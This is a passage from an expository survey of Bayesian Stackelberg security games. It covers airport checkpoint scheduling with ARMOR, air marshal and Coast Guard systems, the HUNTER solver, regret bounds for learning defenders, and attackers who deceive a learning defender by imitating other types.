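Casorrán and colleagues measured the effect on 270 random games with two to six types and ten to thirty actions for each player. The first upper limit was on average 32 per cent above the true optimum for DOBSS and 8 per cent for the program without M. But the tighter program has many more constraints, so each of its linear programs takes longer to solve, which offset much of the gain. The two programs were about equally fast when all payoffs lay between 0 and 10. When a tenth of the payoffs could be as high as 100, the tighter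 program was faster, with DOBSS a close second.

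## From 2007: use at an airport and larger sets of types

In August 2007, the airport police in Los Angeles began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a scheduling program built around DOBSS, to decide where to inspect cars on the roads into the airport. In November they also began using it to schedule dog patrols in the terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008) explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* how they modelled both decisions as Bayesian Stackelberg games.

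### From expert estimates to a daily schedule

In the checkpoint game, the police choose a combination of roads for a given time slot, and the attacker picks one road or does not attack. The payoffs depend on the attacker's type, the damage an attack by that road could do, and the chance that officers at a checkpoint would catch the attacker. Heavier traffic lowers that chance. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker may benefit from the publicity even if caught. The dog-patrol game works the same way, with terminals instead of roads.

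A type stands for a class of attackers with similar aims and means. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) mentions serious terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals. A well-financed terrorist could do far more damage than an amateur, so the police have more to lose from the terrorist's attack. In the paper's example, the attacker is the terrorist with probability 0.2 and the amateur with probability 0.8. The real number of types is secret, but the police asked for at least four.

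Security experts supplied the payoffs and the type probabilities. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) notes that the attacker would be the ideal source for the attacker's payoffs, but the experts had to estimate them from intelligence. The experts also provided formulas that convert conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs, so officers do not have to enter a new table for every schedule. ARMOR builds and solves a separate game for each time slot. When new intelligence arrives, the police can add a type or change the probabilities before the next game. They have to work out for themselves what past incidents imply about the attacker's type.

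Pita and colleagues illustrate the last step with three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints. C matters much less than the other two, so the best commitment might be as follows:

| Checkpoints | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 |
| A and C | 0.15 |
| B and C | 0.15 |

Roads A and B each have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time, and C has one 30 per cent of the time. ARMOR picks one of the three possible pairs of roads at random, weighted to match these percentages, and shows it to the officers as a definite schedule.

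Officers can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They can do this when they know something the model does not include, such as a tip about a particular road. Each override changes the policy. If an officer forbids a checkpoint on C, all the probability moves to A and B, and C has no cover. Frequent overrides could therefore replace the best commitment with a much worse one. ARMOR warns officers when they force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one, but it does not stop them. Jain and colleagues report that, in practice, officers chose not to modify the schedules. Their main objection was to the first dog-patrol schedules, which were so detailed that they left no room to respond to events.

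### How much better the schedule is in the model

Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's policy with a uniform one, under which the police use every available action equally often. They used two attacker types and varied the probability of each. With one checkpoint, ARMOR's policy gave the police a higher expected payoff for every mix of types. When the second type had a probability of 90 per cent, for example, the expected payoff was −1.72 under ARMOR's policy and −2.112 under the uniform one. With two or three checkpoints, the second type preferred not to attack, so the two policies gave equal payoffs when the attacker was certain to be of that type.

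The difference was larger for dog patrols. In the game for one Friday, six dog teams placed uniformly gave the police an expected payoff of −1.47. Three teams scheduled by ARMOR gave 1.37, and six gave 4.50.

ARMOR was certain to win these comparisons, because DOBSS finds the defender's best commitment and the uniform policy is one of the commitments available. Under the same payoffs and assumptions about attackers, the uniform policy cannot do better, so only the size of the gap is informative. The police had also not been using a uniform policy before ARMOR. They had rotated a checkpoint among the roads with small random changes, never using the same road two days in a row.

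Jain and colleagues therefore simulated an attacker who watches the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looks for simple patterns. The police had one checkpoint for five roads, and the researchers drew the value of each target at random. Over 100 trials, ARMOR's policy had a higher average payoff than a fixed rotation or a random schedule that never repeated a checkpoint on consecutive days. This simulation is a better test of the change at the airport, because it compares ARMOR with something close to the old practice and the attacker has to learn the policy by watching.

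When Pita and colleagues varied the type probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 in the game with two checkpoints, the probability of choosing each pair of checkpoints hardly changed. This is probably because a mixed best commitment usually lies at some type's switching point, as in the guard example. Only the attackers' payoffs determine where these points are, while the type probabilities help determine which one is best.

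Errors in the attackers' payoffs could therefore do more harm than errors in the prior. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack and found the same policy with one or three checkpoints, and nearly the same one with two. But this change affects only the defender's payoffs and leaves every attacker's best response unchanged. Taylor and colleagues accept that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily. They also tested the tie-breaking rule in the dog-patrol game. The police did about equally well whether an indifferent attacker chose the target that was best for the police, the worst one or a random one, so an unlucky tie did not cause the large loss seen in the guard example.

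Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which volunteers played the attacker and tried to steal treasure from pirates, who represented the police. The volunteers knew the payoffs, but depending on the condition they could learn nothing about the defence, some of it, or the exact policy. ARMOR's method beat the uniform policy in every condition. This is evidence that the method works against people who do not always choose their best response, although volunteers playing for small payments may behave quite differently from terrorists.

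### What the airport's records can show

Records of checkpoint use confirm that the schedule was no longer a simple rotation. Pita and colleagues report how use was divided among five checkpoints during the same shift in two different weeks, and the shares correspond to 21 placements a week. One checkpoint went from one placement in the first week to five in the second, and another from none to three. An attacker who watched only one of these weeks could have estimated the policy poorly, whereas the model assumes that the attacker knows it exactly.

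The records of what officers found are harder to interpret. By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at ARMOR's checkpoints. That month, they found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Jain and colleagues also report that officers at checkpoints detected four drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008.

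However, the number of checkpoints grew at the same time. Taylor and colleagues explain that the police had previously staffed one checkpoint a day, in a fixed place. With a larger budget, they began to run several and move them during the day. With more checkpoints, the police would probably have found more guns and drugs under any schedule.

Even with a constant number of checkpoints, the number of finds would be an ambiguous measure of how well the schedule works. A schedule that deters attackers leaves fewer of them to catch, and nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues consider switching such a system on and off to measure its effect impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain and colleagues add that the results would not apply to permanent use, because attackers respond to the security they have observed over time and would behave differently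 if it kept changing.

The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional committee that "LAX is safer today than it was eighteen months ago", partly because of ARMOR. Israeli transport-security experts who reviewed the airport called the system a key component of its defences. Experts like these would probably have noticed an obvious flaw, but neither their opinions nor the records show how many attacks ARMOR prevented.

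### Air marshals and the Coast Guard

The US Federal Air Marshal Service began a trial of IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) in October 2009. *IRIS* (Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, 2009) models the scheduling of marshals as a Stackelberg game in which a terrorist chooses a flight to attack. Jain and colleagues describe distinct attacker types only for the airport game, although the solver behind IRIS can handle several types. The main difficulty for the air marshals was the number of targets. There are tens of thousands of flights a day, and DOBSS could not solve games of that size.

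The solver, ERASER-C, uses the fact that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard covers it. DOBSS treats every combination of guarded targets as a separate action, so three guards and ten targets give 120 actions. ERASER-C needs only ten probabilities, one for each target, plus constraints to ensure that real guards can provide the cover. For air marshals, these constraints describe the tours each marshal can fly. With this method, Jain and colleagues could schedule a week of 2,571 flights in less than 15 minutes.

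The experts also needed a quicker way to supply payoffs. Each flight needs four payoffs, one for each side with and without a marshal on board, or 10,284 values for that week. IRIS calculates them from general attributes of flights, and in a test the experts had to enter only 114 values.

ERASER-C has fewer defender actions to consider, but it still needs a response variable for every combination of type and target. In a test with ten targets, one guard and four attacker types, ERASER-C took 0.244 seconds, DOBSS took 0.524 seconds, and the older method, which merges the types, took 5,138 seconds. Jain and colleagues found that with a single guard, the running times of ERASER-C and DOBSS grew similarly as the number of types increased.

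The US Coast Guard's system for port patrols, PROTECT, replaced the perfectly rational attacker with one who makes mistakes. According to *PROTECT* (2012), the paper that presents the system, this was apparently the first practical use of the quantal response model. In the usual form of that model, an attacker who expects a payoff V(x, j) from target j chooses it with the following probability:

exp(λV(x, j)) / Σk exp(λV(x, k))

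Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over all targets k, and λ (lambda) measures how reliably the attacker chooses well. The attacker picks a target at random when λ is zero and comes closer to a best response as λ grows.

In the guard example with x = 0.74, type A expects only 0.04 more from target 1 than from target 2. With λ = 10, it chooses target 1 only about 60 per cent of the time. If the guard lowers x to 0.70, the difference grows to 0.20 and type A chooses target 1 about 88 per cent of the time. A defender who uses this model therefore has a reason to avoid the switching point. Taylor and colleagues had already found that policies designed to exploit people's mistakes could do better than ARMOR's against some volunteers.

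The Coast Guard started using PROTECT in Boston in April 2011 and considered it a success there. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York followed in early 2012, and then the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

### Searching through more types

Four types may be enough for an airport, but a model of crime on a road network might need a separate type for every path a criminal could take. Yin and Tambe reported in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty* (2012) that no existing exact method could handle more than about 50 types, even with only five actions per player.

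One of those methods, HBGS, applies branch and bound to a tree in which each level fixes the response of one more type. It gets its upper bounds by solving many smaller games, which takes time, and the bounds can still be too loose to rule out many branches.

Yin and Tambe's solver, HUNTER, searches a similar tree with tighter limits. Their example has one guard, two targets and two attacker types, with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. If the guard is at target 1 with probability x, the defender's expected payoff is x when the attacker strikes target 1 and 1 − 2x when it strikes target 2. Type 1 strikes target 1 as long as x is at most 2/3, and type 2 as long as x is at most 1/2.

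HUNTER gets its upper limit from an easier problem, which lets the defender split its policy differently against each type. Suppose x = 2/3. Against type 2, the defender may treat this as a mixture that uses x = 1/2 two-thirds of the time and x = 1 the rest of the time, with type 2 responding to each part separately. The defender gets 1/2 from the first part and −1 from the second, for an average of 0. In the real game, type 2 responds to the overall probability of 2/3 by striking target 2, and the defender gets −1/3. The defender can also choose not to split its policy, so the easier problem never gives a payoff below the real one. The easier problem is also an ordinary linear program whose size grows only in proportion to the number of types.

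The search then goes as follows:

1. With neither response fixed, the solution of the easier problem is x = 2/3, which gives an upper limit of 0.560. The real payoff from this policy is 0.507.
2. HUNTER requires type 2 to strike target 1, which means that x is at most 1/2. The upper limit is now 0.5. This is less than 0.507, so HUNTER discards the branch.
3. HUNTER requires type 2 to strike target 2 instead. The upper limit is 0.507, which the policy x = 2/3 already achieves, so this policy is the best commitment.

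HUNTER has found the answer without fixing the response of type 1. In larger games, it always continues from the branch with the highest limit. It next fixes the response of the type for which the easier problem's solution is spread most evenly over different actions.

HUNTER also saves time by using Benders decomposition, which splits the easier problem into one piece for each type. Each piece produces constraints that cap the defender's payoff against that type. A cap that holds for a set of policies also holds for any subset of them, so HUNTER can reuse the constraints further down the tree. In games with 50 types, this reuse and the rule for choosing the next type together cut the average time from 51.5 to 14.0 seconds.

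Yin and Tambe compared the three solvers on random games, with 30 games of each size and a limit of one hour:

| Types | Actions per player | HUNTER, average time | DOBSS and HBGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 17.7 seconds | no game solved in an hour |
| 10 | 13 | 108.3 seconds | more than 30 minutes |

HUNTER alone could solve games with 200 types and five actions, in about 19 minutes on average. Such a game has around 6 × 10¹³⁹ response profiles, but HUNTER examined an average of 5,328 points in the tree. The problem is still NP-hard, so some games of this size could take far longer.

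A defender who can accept a slightly worse policy can stop the search early. With 100 types, HUNTER took 178 seconds to find the best policy, but within 30 seconds it had found one whose payoff was provably within 5 points of the best, which averaged 60.2.

### Turning continuous uncertainty into types

A list of types describes some kinds of uncertainty only crudely. An attacker's payoff could be any number in a range, guards may not carry out the policy exactly, and an attacker may misjudge the probabilities it observes. Yin and Tambe handle all three by drawing samples from the distribution of payoffs and errors and treating each sample as an attacker type. With S samples, each type has a probability of 1/S, and HUNTER solves the resulting game.

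An error in execution or observation can count as a type because it has the same effect as a change in payoffs. In the guard example, if type A sees the guard at target 1 with probability x + 0.05 instead of x, it switches to target 2 when the true x reaches 0.70 instead of 0.75. If it sees x − 0.05, it switches at 0.80. Suppose both errors are equally likely and type B makes none. At x = 0.75, half of the type A attackers would strike target 2, and the defender's expected loss would be 0.60. The best commitment is then x = 0.70, with a loss of 0.46. Sampling thus gives the defender a safety margin that fits the likely size of the errors.

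Yin and Tambe tested HUNTER on 30 random security games with five targets and one guard, in which execution and observation errors could each change a probability by up to 0.1. They compared it with BRASS and RECON, two earlier methods designed to cope with uncertainty, and evaluated every policy on 10,000 new samples. With 100 samples, HUNTER found a better policy than both other methods in all 30 games. On average, it scored 0.9 higher than BRASS, which averaged −5.2, and 0.8 higher than RECON, which averaged −5.1. With 20 samples, it did better than BRASS in 27 games and better than RECON in 24.

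The comparison with RECON is somewhat one-sided. RECON chooses the policy that does best under the worst possible errors, while Yin and Tambe scored the policies by their average payoff.

Sampling also uses up much of HUNTER's extra capacity. If there are already several types, each needs its own samples, so five types with 20 samples each become a game with 100 types. HUNTER solved such games in just under four minutes on average, and took more than nine minutes with six types. The samples must also come from a known distribution. In these tests HUNTER drew them from the true one, which a real defender may not know.

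## From 2009: defenders without a reliable prior

In the example with one guard and two targets, the best commitment was to cover target 1 three-quarters of the time, because 60 per cent of attackers were of type A and preferred that target. Suppose the estimate is wrong and only 40 per cent are of type A. Each type still strikes the same target, but most attacks now fall on target 2, which the guard covers only a quarter of the time. The expected loss is 0.55, whereas a guard who knew the true shares would choose x = 1/4 and lose 0.45. An even split loses 0.50 under either prior, because each target is open half the time.

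| Commitment | All type A | 60% type A | 40% type A | All type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 3/4** | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| **x = 1/2** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **x = 1/4** | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In this game, a wrong prior causes no extra loss as long as it gives the more common type the higher probability. If it favours the less common type, the extra loss equals the difference between type A's true share and one half, which is 0.10 when that share is 40 per cent and 0.50 when there are no type A attackers.

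### Planning for the worst case

The even split is the guard's maximin strategy, the policy with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the attacker does. A defender can compute it from its own payoffs alone, but this makes no use of what the defender knows about the attacker. The guard gives up 0.05 if the 60 per cent estimate was right, and 0.25 if every attacker is of type A.

Many defenders know something about attackers but have no probabilities for them. A defender with a list of types can plan for the worst one, a problem that Letchford and colleagues showed to be hard even to approximate. They also studied a defender who knows only a range for each of the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the guard knows that an attacker values each target at between 1 and 3. For any x between 1/4 and 3/4, the attacker could choose either target, so the guard has to plan for an attack on the less protected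 one and should again split its time evenly.

The guard can do better when the ranges are narrower. If target 1 is worth between 2 and 3 to the attacker and target 2 is worth exactly 1, the attacker prefers target 1 whenever x is below 2/3, so the guard can limit its loss to about 1/3 by choosing x just under 2/3. In larger games, finding the best policy for given ranges is NP-hard.

Other robust methods deal with doubts about the attacker's behaviour. The Coast Guard's quantal response model needs an estimate of how reliably attackers choose well. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) needs only a fixed margin. It assumes the attacker may choose any action whose payoff is within that margin of the best, and plans for the one that is worst for the defender. With a margin of 0.1 and the original prior, the guard would stop just short of x = 0.725 and lose about 0.455. According to the paper,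 this method may be more conservative than models that specify why attackers err, since the defender also gives up some payoff to guard against mistakes that attackers may never make.

### What a response reveals

A defender who faces many attacks can learn from them instead. Each response shows which best-response region the current commitment lies in, where a region is the set of commitments that lead to the same response. Suppose all attackers have type A's payoffs, but the guard does not know those payoffs. The guard tries x = 1/2 and sees an attack on target 1, so the switching point must be higher. It then tries the midpoint of 1/2 and 1, and keeps halving the interval that contains the switching point. Ten rounds locate the switching point to within about a thousandth, and the guard can then set x just below it.

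For games with more defender actions, Letchford and colleagues located the surfaces between regions by binary search along lines between commitments that drew different responses. Once the algorithm has a starting point in every region, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of defender actions, the square of the number of attacker actions and the number of digits of precision. The method can miss very small regions.

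They also considered a defender who knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. The defender tries one commitment on each side of a type's switching point, keeping each in place long enough to measure how often attackers choose each action. In the guard example, moving from x = 0.74 to x = 0.76 makes type A stop attacking target 1 but doesn't change type B's choice. The fall in the share of attacks on target 1 is therefore type A's share of the population. Two such trials per type are enough to estimate how common each type is.

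Letchford and colleagues doubted that security agencies could use these methods, because a defender suffers real attacks while it experiments. They assumed that the defender faces a new attacker each round, or one who ignores the future, so no attacker has a reason to mislead the defender.

### Regret

Later work counts the cost of the experiments. A learner's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best fixed commitment would have earned, in expectation, and what the learner earned:

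Regret(T) = T · U(x*) − [U(x₁) + U(x₂) + … + U(x_T)]

Here U(x) is the defender's expected payoff from commitment x under the true distribution of types, x* is the best commitment, and x₁ to x_T are the commitments the learner used. A guard who keeps to x = 3/4 when only 40 per cent of attackers are of type A has a regret of 0.10 per round, or 1,000 after 10,000 rounds. The regret of a "no-regret" algorithm grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

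Personnat and colleagues studied a defender who faces N attackers in every round. Each attacker has one of n types and chooses among m actions, and the defender has k actions. The defender knows every type's payoffs but not the distribution of types. No attacker's payoff depends on what the other attackers do, and each attacker responds to the current commitment without considering later rounds.

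In the easier case, called type feedback, the defender learns the attackers' types after each round. The algorithm uses the commitment that would have earned the most against the types seen so far. The guard would choose x = 3/4 as long as it had met more attackers of type A than of type B.

Surprisingly, this works well with many attackers. Ten attackers with three types each can appear in 59,049 combinations, and if the types are correlated, estimating the probability of every combination would take a very long time, but the defender needs to know only the payoff from each commitment. Within a best-response region, this payoff changes at a constant rate as the commitment changes, and for small k there are relatively few regions. Personnat and colleagues proved that the estimated payoffs are therefore close to the true ones for all commitments at once, even while the estimated distribution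 of types is still poor.

Under action feedback, the defender sees only what the attackers did. All commitments within a region draw each combination of actions with the same frequency, so the defender learns about the whole region by trying one commitment. The algorithm treats the regions like slot machines with unknown payouts. It gives each region an optimistic score, which is the best estimated payoff in the region plus a bonus that shrinks as the defender tries the region more often. It then plays in the region with the highest score.

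The regret bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| What the defender sees | Regret is at most of the order of |
|---|---|
| Types, which are independent across attackers | √(min(k, Nn) · T) |
| Types, which may be correlated | √(min(k, nᴺ) · T) |
| Actions only | min(√(k · Nᵏnᵏm²ᵏ), nᴺ) · √T |

No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(min(k, Nn) · T) in any of these settings. With type feedback, adding attackers therefore hardly affects regret once they outnumber the defender's actions. With action feedback, the bound is exponential in either the number of defender actions or the number of attackers. Personnat and colleagues left open whether some algorithm could avoid this exponential dependence. Such an algorithm would still have a running time exponential in k unless P = NP.

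For the airport's four types, with one attacker per round and type feedback, the regret bound is roughly 2√T. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the bound on average regret falls to 0.01 after about 40,000 attacks. Rangers who face poachers every day might eventually see that many attacks, but an airport will not.

### When the payoffs are unknown too

*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* drops the assumption that the defender knows each type's payoffs. One attacker arrives per round, and the defender doesn't know the probability of each type either.

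If the defender sees only the attackers' actions, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret in a practical number of rounds. Let b be the number of bits needed to write each attacker payoff. For every algorithm, there is a game with a small, fixed number of actions and types in which regret is still of the order of 2²ᵇ after about 2²ᵇ rounds, so the average regret per round has not shrunk. With 32-bit payoffs, 2²ᵇ is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

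The proof uses a large collection of games, each with one small region of commitments in which every type chooses the only action that benefits the defender. The region is in a different place in each game, and the defender sees the same responses everywhere outside it. The halving method works because each response shows which side the switching point is on. The responses in these games don't provide that information, so the defender has to try one small region after another.

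Type feedback makes learning possible again. The algorithm works in stages, with a tolerance ε that starts at 1/n and halves after each stage:

1. The defender plays any commitment still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds and counts how often each type appears. It sets aside types that are too rare to matter at this tolerance.
2. For each common type it has not yet studied, the defender maps the best-response regions. To learn how a type responds to a commitment, it repeats the commitment until that type appears, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
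3. The defender discards every commitment whose estimated payoff is clearly too low. Those that remain are within 14nε of the best payoff.

A stage lasts about 1/ε² rounds, and the defender loses at most about nε per round, so the long stages use only good commitments. Over all stages, the regret is about n²√T plus a term that grows only as (log T)². For a fixed number of defender actions, that extra term is polynomial in the number of types, the number of attacker actions and b. It is exponential in the number of defender actions, which is unavoidable even with a single type. The √T growth is also the best possible, because the lower bound of Personnat and colleagues applies even to a defender who knows all the payoffs.

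A defender has type feedback if it can learn the attacker's type after an attack. Police who arrest a smuggler may learn which type they faced, but if the smuggler escapes, they may know only which road the smuggler took.

### Answering as another type

An attacker who expects to meet the defender again has a reason to distort what the defender learns. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, illustrate this with the same game as the guard example with only type A. If type A is honest, the guard settles on x = 3/4, type A gains 0.75 and the guard loses 0.25.

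Now suppose type A behaves from the start as if both targets were worth 1, striking target 1 when x is below 1/2 and target 2 when x is above 1/2. The guard concludes that the switching point is 1/2 and settles there. Type A then strikes target 1, as an attacker with equal values might, and gains 1.5. The guard's loss doubles to 0.50. More observation does not help, because type A behaves exactly like a real attacker with equal values.

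The guard is now playing its maximin strategy. Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that in security games, an attacker who can imitate any type can do no better than to induce the defender to play such a strategy. The defender can always guarantee its maximin payoff, so it will not choose a policy if it expects the attack to leave it with less. This sets a minimum level of cover for whichever target the attacker strikes. A maximin strategy can keep the cover on every target at its minimum simultaneously, and the attacker can then strike the target it likes best. In the guard example, the attacker cannot bring the cover on the target it strikes below one half, whatever type it imitates.

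If the defender's maximin strategy gives every target some cover but none full cover, every optimal pretence by the attacker leads the defender to play that strategy. One such pretence is to act as if the attacker's gains were exactly the defender's losses. The defender can work out its maximin strategy without observing anyone, so the effort spent on learning is wasted.

Gan, Guo and colleagues ignored both sides' losses during the learning period and assumed that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards. An attacker that dropped the pretence could sometimes gain more for a while, but would reveal the deception.

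### Committing to a rule for reported types

The deception works because the attacker can predict that the defender will use the best commitment against whichever type it thinks it faces. Gan, Guo and colleagues therefore proposed that the defender commit to a rule that assigns a policy to each type the attacker may appear to be. The attacker knows the rule and chooses which type to imitate. For simplicity, the researchers treat the whole learning phase as a single step in which the attacker reports a type.

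Let type C be an attacker who gains 1 from either target, and suppose first that only types A and C exist. The guard announces that it will use x = 3/4 for a reported A and x = 0.51 for a reported C. A real type C then strikes target 2, the slightly less protected one. A type A attacker posing as type C has to do the same and gains only 0.51, so it is better off being honest and gaining 0.75. This small change lowers the guard's loss against type A back to 0.25 and raises its loss against type C by only 0.01.

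The remedy fails if type B is also possible. Target 2 is type B's favourite, so type B can now gain 1.53 by posing as type C. If the guard steers type C towards target 1 instead, type A can gain by posing as type C. As long as the rule gives one fixed answer to each report, the guard loses at least 0.50 against either A or B.

The guard does better by randomising its response. Suppose it responds to a reported C by tossing a coin between x = 0.51 and x = 0.49. An attacker posing as type C must then strike each target half the time, which gives A or B an average of 1.02. The guard can make honest reporting slightly more attractive by covering the favourite target of a reported A or B 65 per cent of the time, which gives the honest attacker 1.05. The guard then loses 0.35 against these types, compared with 0.50 if they deceive it and 0.25 if it knew their types.

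This rule works only if the guard cannot abandon it. Once an attacker has honestly revealed that it is type A, the guard would prefer to raise the cover on target 1 from 65 to 75 per cent, and an attacker who expected that would not be honest.

### Finding a good rule

Gan, Guo and colleagues had no prior with which to average over types, so they compared rules by their "efficiency". They shifted all payoffs so that none was negative, then divided the defender's payoff against each type by what it would have been if that type were honest. A rule's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They could not usefully compare rules by worst-case payoff, because no rule can earn more than the maximin payoff against an attacker whose interests are directly opposed to the defender's, and a defender who ignores deception is already guaranteed that much.

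Their algorithm tests whether a given efficiency is achievable. It ranks the attacker types by the defender's payoff against each if it were honest, then works down the ranking. For each type, it gives every target the least cover needed to ensure that an attack there leaves the defender with the required share of the honest payoff and that no higher-ranked type gains by posing as this one. The cover never exceeds what the defender would use against an honest attacker of that type. The algorithm then checks whether the resulting rule achieves the required efficiency, and a binary search finds the highest achievable value.

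This takes polynomial time in security games and produces a rule under which every attacker type does best by being honest. The same problem is NP-hard in general Stackelberg games.

The algorithm needs a finite list of types. For unknown or infinitely many types, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggested a rule of thumb based on quantal response. The defender uses the usual best commitment against the reported type, but randomly chooses which of that type's best responses to steer the attacker towards, favouring those that are better for the defender. An honest attacker loses nothing, because its best responses are all equally good for it, but an impostor may have to strike a target it does not want.

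They tested these rules on random games, typically with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 attacker types. When all the types were random, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. When the list also included an attacker with interests directly opposed to the defender's, the other types had a strong incentive to imitate it, and a defender who ignored deception did much worse. The optimal rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the payoff the defender would have received without deception, and the rule of thumb usually fell between the optimal rule and ignoring deception. Deception was therefore mainly a danger in these games when there was one particular type worth imitating. Real defenders can seldom rule that type out, since some attackers do want what the defender fears.

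### Rules for a defender with a prior

When the defender does have a prior, it can choose the rule with the highest expected payoff, as Gan, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). In their example, a ranger patrols one of two areas. Two equally likely types of poacher differ in how much they gain from each area. The ranger earns 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher succeeds.

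| Ranger's approach | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One policy for both types (Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium) | 0 |
| Learning the type and ignoring deception | 0 |
| The best rule for reported types | 0.2475 |
| Learning the type from honest poachers | 0.25 |

Under the best rule, the ranger uses the same two policies as one who ignores deception. The only difference is that the ranger steers the second type towards area 2, which is slightly worse for the ranger. If the first type posed as the second, it would also have to go to area 2, which is worth little to it. The ranger thus gets almost the full benefit of knowing the type by giving up the tie-breaking that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium normally assumes.

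Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that the best rule under which all types report honestly gives the defender at least as much utility as the Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium. This is because the defender can always assign the equilibrium policy to every report, which leaves no type with anything to gain from lying. But by ignoring the reports in this way, the defender gives up whatever they could have gained by treating types differently.

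Finding the best rule is hard, however. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff when there are n types. Letchford and colleagues had found the same limit for the equilibrium itself. The problem becomes tractable if the number of types is fixed, or if the rule may randomise its answers and must make honesty optimal for every type.

### Deception beyond security games

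In other Stackelberg games, deception can lead to many more outcomes. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proved that a follower can fake its payoffs to steer a learning leader to any combination of commitment and response that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. The follower can compute suitable false payoffs in polynomial time.

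In one of their examples, the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 from its first action if the leader chooses its second action, and 0 otherwise. The follower always gets 0.1 from its second action. An honest follower plays its first action as long as the leader plays its own first action no more than 90 per cent of the time, so the leader chooses 90 per cent and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower acts as if its second action were worth 0.99, the leader chooses 1 per cent. The follower's payoff rises to 0.99 and the leader's falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

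Leaders get only weak protection from such deception by keeping secret the payoffs a follower would use to plan it. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* that a follower can learn the best deception in a polynomial number of trials by pretending to have various payoffs and watching which commitment the leader chooses in response.

### Making deception too expensive

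These results count only the payoffs after the learning phase. If deception lowers the attacker's payoff in every round during that phase, the defender can exploit that loss. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) does so for attackers who care less about later rounds than about the present one, perhaps because they may not be around for long. Such attackers will not accept a large loss now for a gain much later, so their responses stay close to their true best responses, and a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors can still work.

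The hardest case is a single attacker who returns every round and is as patient as the defender. A result about pricing, the No Learning Theorem, suggests that the defender gains nothing by reacting to this attacker's past behaviour. If a seller repeatedly offers the same kind of item to one buyer whose valuation never changes, no pricing policy that reacts to past purchases earns more on average than repeating the best single price. A buyer who expects to pay more after revealing a high valuation will hide it.

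*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* shows that pricing is an exception. Its general method is to play the ordinary equilibrium commitment until the last round, then switch to a policy designed for a group of types if every earlier response matched that group's. Players outside the group can benefit from the switch only by imitating the group in every round, and in a long enough game they lose more by imitating than they gain from the switch.

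The guard can do something similar if the same attacker returns for 39 rounds. It uses x = 0.74 for the first 38. In the last round it uses x = 1/4 if every earlier attack was on target 2, and x = 3/4 otherwise. To imitate type B, type A would have to give up 0.04 in each of 38 rounds, or 1.52 in all, to gain 1.5 in the last. Type B would lose 1.96 by attacking target 1 once, also to gain 1.5. Both would lose more than they gained, so neither type imitates the other. With the original prior, the guard's total expected loss is 17.43, compared with 17.55 if it used x = 3/4 throughout. The reduction is less than one per cent because the guard uses what it has learned in only one round.

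The leader can gain more in a two-round example from the same paper, where a policy that reacts to the first response earns 5 3/8 per round, against 5 1/6 for the best fixed commitment. Part of the gain comes from the leader's promise to reward one type in the second round for a first-round response that type would not otherwise have chosen. The paper also proves that in random games, under mild conditions, the probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches one as the number of types grows.

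These gains are all averages over a prior. The same paper contrasts them with an earlier result by Balseiro and colleagues on a closely related problem, in which the leader wants the best guaranteed payoff instead of the best average and can do no better than repeat a fixed policy. A defender who has no prior and plans for the worst case may therefore gain nothing by learning from a patient attacker.

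## From 2010: commitment in games with many moves

A defender who commits to a policy that reacts to the attacker's earlier moves can use those moves as evidence about the attacker's type. The defender can also promise to reward one move and threaten to punish another. Threats and promises work even when the defender knows the attacker's type, so they are easiest to understand in games without hidden types.

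### A threat and a promise

Suppose a thief has stolen a painting from a museum. The thief either returns it or sells it, and the museum then responds:

| Thief's move | Museum's response | Museum's payoff | Thief's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| return | pay a reward | −2 | 2 |
| return | refuse to pay | 0 | 0 |
| sell | drop the case | −6 | 3 |
| sell | hunt the thief | −8 | 1 |

This is a small game tree. One player moves at each branching point, and each end point has a payoff for both players. A commitment gives the probability of each available move at every point where the defender may have to move.

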